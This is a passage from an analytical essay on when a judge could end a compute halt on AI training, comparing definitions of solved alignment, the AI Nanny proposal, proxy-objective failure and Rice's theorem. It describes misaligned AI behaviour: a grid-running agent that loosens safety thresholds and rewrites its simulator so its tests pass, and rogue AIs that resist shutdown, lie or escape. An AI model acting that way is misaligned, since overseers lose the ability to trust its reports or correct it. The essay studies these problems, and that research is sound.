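Mathematicians have also found that it is easy to write down the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no natural numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. His version compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is fairly harmless, because nobody will ever get a proof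 of the false statement past the checker.

A statement that is too weak is worse, because somebody may well prove it. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and Buzzard counts around 38 cases where the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than this, and a reader can find the gap by comparing the code with the paper. Somebody checking a formal definition of "unacceptable outcome" could compare it only with people's unwritten and conflicting ideas.

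Another example in Buzzard's post helps J less than it first seems to. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he thinks the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. That is reasonable for groups, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. It would be bad reasoning for a safety property, because the more outcomes the drafters forget to include in B, the easier the statement is to prove.

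Without an exact statement, J would have to weigh experiments and arguments. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as they do for a mathematical proof. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI is "fuzzy", and they think that human judgement about such questions is systematically flawed. They compare this to the belief of most nineteenth-century physicists that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether.

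Physicists eventually found their mistake by experiment. In alignment, according to Bowkis and colleagues, the experiment that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Until then, people might be unable to tell whether the field is mostly right or mostly wrong.

They mainly criticize the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, and they don't show that every question in the field is so hard to judge. Some are much closer to the multiplication example. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. For such failures, rerunning the benchmark is far easier than inventing the fix. But the paper warns that these measurements are only proxies for how a system behaves after release, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

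Recognising a solution to alignment as a whole may still turn out to be easier than finding one. The Riemann hypothesis shows only that the gap in difficulty can be enormous when people agree on the statement and the rules of proof before anyone finds a solution. J does not yet have an agreed statement or agreed rules of proof.

### Obeying the rule while nobody can apply the test

A defender of the halt could concede all this and reply that J doesn't need to recognise S today. If a developer asks to train a system with 10²⁶ FLOP and J doesn't know whether S is true, J refuses. Similarly, villagers can obey an order not to drink from a well until somebody has tested the water, even if the nearest laboratory is a hundred miles away.

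This answer is correct but limited. Under the default, it is always clear what everyone must do, so circularity does not make the rule meaningless or impossible to enforce. Someone who thinks a large training run would probably kill everyone may also be content to leave the halt in place indefinitely.

But as long as the village has no access to a laboratory, the order has the same effect as a permanent ban. A politician who calls the halt temporary is making a prediction about research, and the wording of the rule doesn't help that prediction come true. Even measures with a built-in expiry date can last a long time. In a comment on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a forum post about a related plan, Richard Kennaway pointed out that Britain introduced its present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

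The default of staying halted also fails to protect anyone from a judge who is confident and wrong. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a research programme that knows it has found no solution from one that wrongly believes it has succeeded. The default handles the first case, but in the second J ends the halt, as the rule requires.

To illustrate how large this problem could be, suppose that one in every hundred proposals that reach J would work, and that J judges 95% of both good and bad proposals correctly. Out of 10,000 proposals, J would approve 95 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. The first approval, which ends the halt, would be a mistake about five times in six. J could reduce the risk by demanding much stronger evidence, but it would then also reject more good proposals, and the halt would last longer.

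Finally, people may disagree about whether anyone can recognise S. A company with a promising method will probably say that it can, and some experts will support it. J then has to decide whether they are right, which again requires a definition and evidence.

### A machine in charge of the halt

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) thought governments could not practically stop technology from advancing, and that a very long or permanent ban was undesirable anyway. He instead proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely.

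Goertzel would give the AI Nanny built-in goals that include strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly becoming more intelligent. The Nanny must also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Its exit condition is a 200-year deadline for handing over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a different condition for ending the halt. The Nanny could hold back the Singularity, meaning the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI, until humanity better understands how to bring it about in a good way, or forever. A human judge could start work with that vague phrase and argue about its meaning later, but a machine would need a procedure, in code or in a learned goal, for deciding when humanity understood well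 enough.

The 200-year deadline only sets the latest date for the handover. The Nanny would still have to choose which AI to hand the world to, and many AIs could be more intelligent than the Nanny without being friendly. In a comment on Althaus's post, jimrandomh pointed out that the successor would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would take the sort of research the Nanny is supposed to prevent. Carl Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant only unauthorised or unsupervised research. The Nanny or somebody else would then have to decide what to authorise, which is the same judgement that J has to make.

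Switching off the machine is also hard to specify. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, an earlier forum post, suggested a "shield AI" that would destroy other AIs if they were growing too powerful too quickly. It would stop once the yearly risk had fallen to something like 0.1%, or once it had used up its quota of some resource. A commenter objected that "stops" is surprisingly difficult to express as a preference for an AI, since an AI influences the world merely by existing. The programmer has to say which kinds of influence count as stopping.

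The Nanny would also have to be safe itself. According to jimrandomh, whether people object to an action depends a good deal on how it is presented, so a machine inhibited from taking unpopular actions could describe them misleadingly or split them into steps that look innocent. Goertzel admitted that specifying the goals precisely was hard and had no perfect solution. He gave the Nanny a further goal, to be open-minded about the possibility that it had misunderstood the others, but conceded that it might misunderstand that one too. He argued that the project had to be better than the alternatives, not perfectly safe.

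Critics summed up these problems by calling the Nanny "FAI-complete". LessWrong's *FAI-complete* defines the term as describing any problem whose solution is equivalent to creating friendly AI. The entry cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building a Nanny could require solving all the problems of friendly AI. Vladimir Nesov commented on Althaus's post that a Nanny seemed even harder, because the usual difficulties apply and its builders also want it to carry out one specific wish.

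Goertzel found this implausible. A friendly superintelligence would have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, which he expected to be much harder than building a machine that stays roughly as it is. He has a point, and jimrandomh agreed that limiting an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard, at least for a short time during testing. But jimrandomh thought that an AI with full control over the world would pose most of the same difficulties even with the limit. This is a strong argument that the two problems overlap heavily, but it doesn't show that they are equivalent.

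A compute halt run by people is much less demanding, because its inspectors can count chips and operations without any theory of friendliness. The drafters can also leave S vague for years, as long as J keeps refusing permission, whereas Goertzel's programmers would have to get the Nanny's goals right before they switched it on.

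## What would count as having solved alignment?

J needs a definition of "solved" before it can end a halt, and the definitions researchers have proposed differ widely. They range from the least demanding, which concerns what an AI system is trying to do for its operator, to the most demanding, which concerns how its actions affect humanity.

### An AI that tries to do what its operator wants

The least demanding definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If an AI buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, it is aligned even if H prefers oranges.

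The definition also allows much worse mistakes. An aligned AI might not realise that an action has a terrible side effect, or might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The second AI could kill everyone, and the first would still have met the definition. Christiano accepts this because he wants a name for one urgent part of a larger problem, and he expects the other parts to need different techniques. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but J has to decide whether large training runs can safely resume, so it would have to consider these mistakes too.

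To apply the definition, J would have to establish what a system is trying to do. Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "motive" means for an AI. J couldn't infer a system's aims from the objective its developers trained for, because the two may differ, as Christiano illustrates with the example of human evolution.

"What H wants" is even less clear, and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. So even under the weakest definition, J depends on some of the research it is waiting for. J would also have to decide who H is, since a company, its customers and its government may want different things.

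### Superintelligent agents that people can use safely

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people have solved the problem when they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, and have avoided a "loss of control".

An AI has gone rogue, in Carlsmith's terms, if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. For example, it might resist being shut down, lie about its abilities or escape from the computers it runs on. A loss of control happens when people fail to correct such behaviour and rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The AIs do not need a common plan and might even fight each other. If people hand power to AIs voluntarily, without being manipulated or coerced, that isn't a loss of control.

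Carlsmith's definition asks for more overall than Christiano's, but a system can pass either test and fail the other. Carlsmith doesn't require an AI to want to help, so a superintelligence that would rather escape could still qualify if people had left it no promising way to do so and could get good work out of it. Christiano's definition excludes that system. His well-meaning AI that accidentally builds a murderous successor passes his test but would fail Carlsmith's.

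J would have to establish that superintelligent agents will not take over, given the options they will actually have, and that people can get most of the benefits from them. The definition also requires people to have built such agents, so a treaty that bans building them until alignment is solved in this sense bans something its own exit condition requires. The drafters could avoid this deadlock by asking instead whether people would be able to build them safely, but J's finding would then be a forecast.

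Carlsmith's earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024) also says that success, strictly speaking, needs no verification. The AI only has to have the right properties, whether or not anyone knows that it does, so a developer could solve alignment by accident. J can't act on a fact nobody knows, so an exit condition has to include evidence even if the definition doesn't. Carlsmith doesn't think people should aim for a proof or a guarantee, whereas PauseAI would demand a guarantee before every large run.

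### Solving, avoiding and handling the problem

Carlsmith distinguishes three ways for people not to fail:

- They **avoid** the problem if they never build superintelligent agents.
- They **handle** it if they build such agents without losing control but can't safely use their main abilities. For example, they might only dare to use them for mathematics.
- They **solve** it if they build such agents, keep control and can safely use those abilities.

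A permanent halt avoids the alignment problem for as long as everyone obeys it. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, so their plan doesn't need anyone to judge whether alignment is solved. A temporary halt also avoids the problem while it lasts. When Carlsmith was writing, the world was avoiding the problem without a halt, because nobody had built a superintelligence yet.

Avoiding the problem may mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith calls that outcome a "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. But he thinks people might get many of the benefits from other sources, such as large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than humans, emulated brains, or biologically enhanced people.

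A compute halt could block some of these routes along with superintelligence. MIRI's proposed cap is below the computation used to train an AI that is already publicly available, so it would probably prevent anyone from training the AIs that are somewhat better than humans. Emulating brains takes so much computing power that Gwern thought governments could delay it by regulating chip factories. A halt would affect biological enhancement much less.

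Avoidance also has to last. As Carlsmith points out in his notes, either nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, or people eventually build them and then keep control or fail to. Ending a halt gives up one means of avoidance. J might also let one laboratory run a superintelligence for mathematics in a sealed building as an intermediate step. That would be a decision to handle the problem, and J could make it without finding that anyone had solved it.

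### Why Carlsmith does not ask for safety at every scale or for ever

Carlsmith doesn't think solving alignment requires "safety at all scales", his term for being able to safely build the most powerful AI that is physically possible. Some people would require it, but Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to try to foresee all the difficulties now, when a much less powerful superintelligence could help with the next step. If that system tried its hardest and could not find a safe way to go further, people would not have found one without it.

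He also does not require "permanent safety", meaning that no loss of control ever happens. He thinks aiming for that would be trying to control the future too tightly. He would rather put later generations in a position to get safe, superintelligent help with their own problems.

These choices make the exit condition much easier to meet. If J had to wait for permanent safety, it would have to predict the behaviour of every AI project for the rest of history. But Carlsmith's definition also leaves out "near-term safety", meaning no loss of control for the first few decades or so. One team could therefore solve alignment even if a rogue AI from another company was already loose, or careless rivals had most of the power.

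That omission is serious for a compute halt, because lifting the halt would let careless developers resume work along with careful ones. Suppose a safe training method costs twice as much as an unsafe one. The difference hardly matters during the halt, when nobody may use either, but afterwards developers could choose the cheaper method. J would therefore have to establish that other developers will adopt the safe method, which depends on prices, laws and inspectors as well as on the method itself.

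### An AI that acts well on humanity's behalf

Friendly AI, whose actions must benefit people in general, is the most demanding of the three ideas. It isn't enough for the AI to obey its operator, or for people to keep a hostile AI under control. According to KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to Yudkowsky's theory, the designers have already lost if the AI ever stops wanting to be friendly. Carlsmith's unwilling but well-guarded superintelligence would fail this test.

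To apply it, J would have to know both what the AI will do and which outcomes are good for humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. J would then have to judge whether the AI had worked this out correctly, even on questions where people alive today might not recognise the right answer.

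Carlsmith thinks such "complete alignment" is unnecessary for getting the main benefits of superintelligence. The classic argument for it assumes that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence, and that pursuing even a slightly wrong goal to the limit would destroy nearly everything of value. He takes neither assumption for granted. He expects that limiting an AI's options and training it to follow rules such as "don't lie" will help, and he wants people to keep the ability to shut it down.

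MIRI's researchers, by contrast, expect a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal to stop people from correcting it. The choice of definition therefore depends partly on a disputed prediction. J can tolerate some errors in a superintelligence's goals if people can restrain and correct it. Otherwise, a definition that relies on restraint could lead J to end the halt just before a catastrophe.

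Yudkowsky later described a far lower bar. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that anyone who got that far could greatly reduce the danger with slightly more effort. This bar shows how hard he thinks the problem is, but it would make a terrible exit condition, because J would have to accept a system with a 49% chance of killing more than a billion people.

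*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments can agree to a halt without agreeing on whose values an AI should have, or even on whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence. It keeps extrapolated volition as a possible answer to the values question for later. The argument is right about starting a halt, but a halt that ends only when friendly AI is solved would still need an answer to that question before it could end.

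### Good goals and stable goals

The task can be split into stating a good goal and making sure the AI keeps it while redesigning itself. Yudkowsky's 2004 list of what friendly AI requires includes both, but he considered neither the hardest part. He thought keeping a well-specified goal stable was relatively straightforward in theory, and choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder.

The hardest part was designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity by default. For example, programmers might train an AI to make people smile, and it might then fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The programmers had chosen something nice, and the AI might never change its goal, but that goal was not the one they intended. J would therefore have to check that the intended goal was good, that the AI had learned it, and that it would not change.

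A narrow task might not need a full statement of what is good. Suppose people ask a superintelligence on a sealed computer to prove a theorem, and tell it not to leave the computer. This instruction looks much easier to write down than the wishes of all humanity. Alpöge and Claude, for example, produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without an exact statement of those wishes. But Claude isn't a superintelligence, so its success is only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would treat an order to stay on the computer.

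The order is also about as hard to define precisely as the shield AI's order to stop, because a proof affects the world outside the computer as soon as people read it. And the AI would have to obey the restriction even if more computing power would help it finish the proof. With a narrow task, J might not have to define a good future, but would still have to find out what the system was really trying to do.

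*AGI Ruin* also objects that a safe but weak system doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky therefore counts success only if the AI can carry out a task big enough to prevent other people from destroying the world.

This objection is much weaker during an effective halt, because the halt stops other developers from building unsealed systems. A sealed theorem-prover could then be worth having for its theorems alone. If the halt ends, other developers could build unsealed systems, and the objection would return in full. A safe theorem-prover would therefore be a good reason for J to grant an exception, but a poor reason to lift the halt for everyone.

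### One system judged by two definitions

Imagine that a president's engineers build a superintelligence that tries to do whatever she wants. It asks her when it is unsure and lets her correct it or switch it off. It could cure diseases if she told it to. But she wants to rule for life, so she tells it to find and imprison her opponents, and it does. Suppose also that J knows all this for certain and the engineers' training method would work equally well for any other operator.

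The system passes Christiano's test, with the president as H, and probably passes Carlsmith's. The AI has not gone rogue, because the president intended it to seize power for her. Carlsmith requires only that some people *could* obtain the benefits, and he says explicitly that a totalitarian regime could misuse superintelligence without failing this part of his definition. But the system is not friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, because it does great harm to people.

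J would have to end the halt if the rule used Christiano's definition, but the halt would continue if it used Yudkowsky's. No experiment could settle the matter, because J already knows everything relevant about the system and its training. The people who chose the definition therefore decided whether the halt would end, perhaps decades earlier and without realizing it.

The drafters could instead use a weaker definition of alignment and add a separate condition about misuse, as Scher and colleagues suggest. This seems better because alignment researchers may be able to find out whether an AI does what its operator wants, but they have no special authority to decide who the operator should be.

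### How near do researchers think a solution is?

Two researchers at Anthropic gave seemingly conflicting reports in 2026. In January, Leike (2026) wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever and that the problem increasingly looked solvable. In September, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

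Much of the difference between Leike and Hubinger comes from the standards they use. Leike's optimism rests on automated audits of current models, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. His target is an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. This AI would then work out how to align a superintelligence. Hubinger was writing about aligning superintelligence, which Leike also calls an unsolved problem. If J adopted Leike's target as its exit condition, the halt could end before anyone knew how to align a superintelligence.

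According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His measure is whether developers can survive their failures and learn from them. He thinks they can, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, compares AI with dangers such as nuclear reactors. By that standard, he said, companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer. Dividing Dalrymple's 5% by a million gives a risk of one in twenty million. J could therefore accept Dalrymple's estimate and still conclude that AI systems fall far short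 of Russell's standard.

The standard for solving alignment may also have to rise with the stakes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned by several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. By this standard, a new model could behave better than the last one and still be further from acceptable, because its rarer mistakes could do much more damage.

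Christiano's definition allows an aligned AI to make disastrous mistakes, but in September he described the danger in terms of outcomes. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Establishing the scientific consensus that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for would require asking these researchers a more exact question than whether alignment is solved, because they could all answer yes to that and mean different things.

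## Why is friendliness hard to define formally and prove?

J, the judge who decides when the halt ends, might distrust every expert and ask for a proof. Researchers would then have to write a specification, which states in mathematics or code what a friendly AI must do or avoid, and prove that a particular system meets it. Nobody has written down everything that people value, and no general method exists for working out what an arbitrary program will do.

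### What a written list leaves out

The simplest specification would be a list of the things people value. In 2004 Yudkowsky objected that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, while people who propose such lists tend to offer four great principles or ten commandments. He imagined numbering the things people care about from 1 to 245. If programmers copied the first ten perfectly, the machine would still give no weight to the other 235, and it might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. It would also lack the ordinary human feelings that a human student would use to interpret the same ten rules.

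Language models learn a great deal about what people value from the text they train on. But it is possible to know what people value without caring about it, as a con man may understand his victim's wishes very well and still cheat him.

Omitting a value such as liberty from a machine's goals can do harm even if the machine has no particular reason to attack it, because the things people value compete for time, money and materials. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically what happens when a machine pursues some of these things and ignores the rest. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but physical limits make it impossible to maximize them all at once. The designer gives the machine a proxy, a stand-in for what the person wants, which depends on only some of the attributes.

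Their example is a website that recommends things to read and watch. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the program to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

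| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Program's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The program's score rises at every stage. The total value also rises at first, to the highest level the limit allows, but then falls below where it started. Someone who tested the program only during the first half would have seen both rise.

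Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, an omitted attribute can fall only to zero, so the loss is modest.

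The second theorem assumes that the objective omits at least one thing and never changes, and that the machine pursues it as far as possible. It also assumes that the trade-offs get worse as the machine goes on, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. These conditions are plausible for a superintelligence with a fixed goal. But the theorem describes the end of the process and doesn't predict when the decline begins, so a weak machine might never get past the stage where everyone gains. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that found the same rise and fall, in which stronger optimisation of a learned proxy first improved the results by the true measure and then made them worse.

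One way to avoid the loss in the same model is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But the designers would then have to protect a large set of attributes that they couldn't list.

People could instead keep replacing the objective, each time naming the attributes that matter most at the moment and letting the machine improve those for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this helps if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. If it may waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

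An incomplete specification might therefore be good enough for a machine that people can keep correcting. Carlsmith and MIRI's researchers disagree about whether people could correct a superintelligence.

### How much would the designers have to say?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much information a safe objective needs. They consider machines given a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the machines bring them about. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and scores well for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

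A designer can forbid this trick after noticing it, but the agent has far too many other possible tricks for anyone to list. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the single easiest outcome to reach if it tried. *D* measures how far the machine must outperform one that pursues an unrelated objective, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Dividing by *p* makes the requirement much larger, because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The objective has to include many acceptable outcomes in case the first ones turn out to be out of reach.

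Suppose the machine must score 0.5 to count as safe, the corresponding figure for an unrelated objective is 0.001, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which any AI company could supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because each outcome in their coding example is an entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Identifying one acceptable record might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of them.

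Marklund and colleagues also assume that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This isn't true of people's values, since somebody who thinks one famine is terrible will almost certainly think the same of the next. A second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good, and the requirement can stay just as large if the outcomes in a group are also about equally easy to reach. But it still assumes that one group reveals nothing about another, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The true requirement depends on how well people's values about some outcomes predict their values about others, which nobody has measured.

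Their other main result is more encouraging. Even a crude objective can do better than leaving the machine idle, if the designers limit how hard the machine pursues it. In the website example, this would mean stopping near the second row of the table. The result also gives some support for a compute halt, since a cap on training may keep systems too weak to exploit the worst gaps in their objectives. But it doesn't help J end the halt, because the gaps become dangerous when capabilities grow.

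### Asking what people would want

Yudkowsky's alternative to a list was coherent extrapolated volition, which is a procedure for finding out what belongs on the list. An AI that followed his 2004 proposal would do roughly this:

1. Build a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to predict how that person's wishes would change.
2. Work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish to be, and had grown up longer together with everyone else.
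3. Estimate how reliable these predictions are.
4. Act where people's predicted wishes agree strongly enough.
5. Find out whether people would want their wishes worked out in this way, and rewrite the procedure if they would not.

In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in the sense that matters here he wants B, since he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

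In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

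The third step matters because some wishes are unpredictable and others contradict each other. A person might not want a banana after getting one, yet complain bitterly if there were none. Yudkowsky also used the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are now. He wanted the AI to be cautious about acting on distant wishes but quick to notice distant objections. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

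### The choices that the procedure leaves open

The procedure avoids a list of values, but its programmers still have to make moral choices, including whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Infants are harder, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, and a faithful extrapolation might turn it into something else entirely. He preferred to give the rest of humanity a say in what happens to infants, though he admitted that a strict believer in individual rights might call this tyranny.

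The programmers must also choose how to idealise people. "Knew more" and "were more the people we wished we were" can conflict, for example if a kind person would become cynical after learning enough. The programmers have to decide which change to make first and how far to go. Yudkowsky accepted that several reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard.

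People's idealised wishes may still conflict. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, and suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. This requires a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, which the phrase "where our wishes cohere" doesn't specify. The choice of scale can change the result. Suppose sixty people have a wish of strength 1 and ten have an opposing wish of strength 7. The ten win by 70 to 60 if the AI adds up the strengths, but the sixty win by 60 to about 26 if it adds up their square roots.

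The outcome might even be cruel. Yudkowsky said there was a real possibility that a selfish 80% of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure. He refused to build in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. This person would have much the same job as J, and Yudkowsky explained why it would be hard. An American from 1800 who saw the United States in 2000 would have been horrified by much of it, including interracial marriage. A much better future would probably horrify people today too, so the Last Judge's horror could mean either that the procedure had failed or that morality had improved.

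### Is an indirect definition easier?

The main argument for the indirect approach is that it needs far less detail. A woman can leave her house to "my grandchildren" without listing their names, and the phrase will cover a grandchild born after she signs the will. "What people would want if they knew more" might similarly cover liberty, friendship and thousands of other things that no programmer remembered to write down. Yudkowsky added that the first version only has to work well enough to determine what should replace it.

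This is a good reply to the problem of omitted values. But a will works because the executor can find out who the grandchildren are, and a court can settle whether an adopted child counts. Nobody can look up what Fred would want after fifty more years of thought, since the improved Fred doesn't exist. Yudkowsky thought the builders could never write the procedure with ordinary programming, so they would have to teach an AI to carry it out. They would then face the inner alignment problem of whether the AI had learned what they meant.

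The procedure's ability to correct itself also has limits. If the first version wrongly gives somebody's wishes no weight, that person's objections will have no weight when the AI considers a second version. This kind of error could therefore become permanent, whereas a small error in a prediction may disappear over time.

Großmann makes a similar point about proposals to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. These are more plausible than proposals that rely on a single correct list of values, but somebody must still define a fair process. Großmann also warns that widely used AI systems can change people's values, so a system may alter the standard by which people later judge it. For example, a government that wanted public approval for its AI could let the AI persuade people before asking for their approval.

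Großmann concludes from problems like these that alignment is not well defined, and criticises MIRI for treating it as something researchers can solve once and for all before development resumes. That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Disagreement about values shows that no neutral fact will settle what J should require, but governments often adopt exact rules on contested subjects. They could agree on a narrow specification, such as a ban on killing or disempowering people, and leave the rest of morality open, though they would still have to express that specification in terms a computer could check.

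### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose that somebody did write a perfect specification. Researchers would then have to show that an AI system meets it, and here people often cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as "always gives the right answer" or "never harms anyone", as opposed to properties of its text, such as its length. It applies to every such property that some programs have and others lack:

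*No algorithm can take any program whatever and always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether the program has the property.*

The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. To see the connection, suppose that somebody has a perfect safety checker. Assume that a program that runs for ever without doing anything counts as safe, and let H be a program that does harm. To find out whether some program A stops when it receives input *i*, write a new program T that does the following:

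1. Run A on *i* and ignore the result.
2. Do whatever H does.

If A stops, T does harm. If A never stops, T never reaches its second step and harms nobody. The checker would therefore classify T as unsafe exactly when A stops, which would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. So no perfect checker exists. If a program that does nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of H.

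Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then, if the calculation ends, follows an instruction to harm humans. No algorithm can predict in every case whether the harm will happen. They conclude that no algorithm can reliably contain a superintelligence by stopping it whenever it would do harm and otherwise letting it run.

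### What the theorem leaves possible

J needs a reliable yes only for one AI system, or for the systems that one method produces, and it can refuse permission whenever the answer is unclear. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because J doesn't have to judge every possible program.

The theorem applies even to ordinary properties such as "adds two numbers correctly". A program could return *a* + *b* unless some unrelated program Q has stopped within *a* steps, in which case it returns *a* + *b* − 1. This program always adds correctly only if Q never stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every Q. But engineers at a calculator company can write a simple adding program and prove that it works, because they don't need a method that checks every possible program.

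Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, such as train schedulers, but they think this cannot help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This part of their argument is weaker than the theorem. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, yet engineers can prove things about the particular programs they install on it. And a machine can simulate a harmful program without connecting the simulation to the outside world. The argument does show that it is hopeless to try to verify a machine that will run any program and has full power to act on the results.

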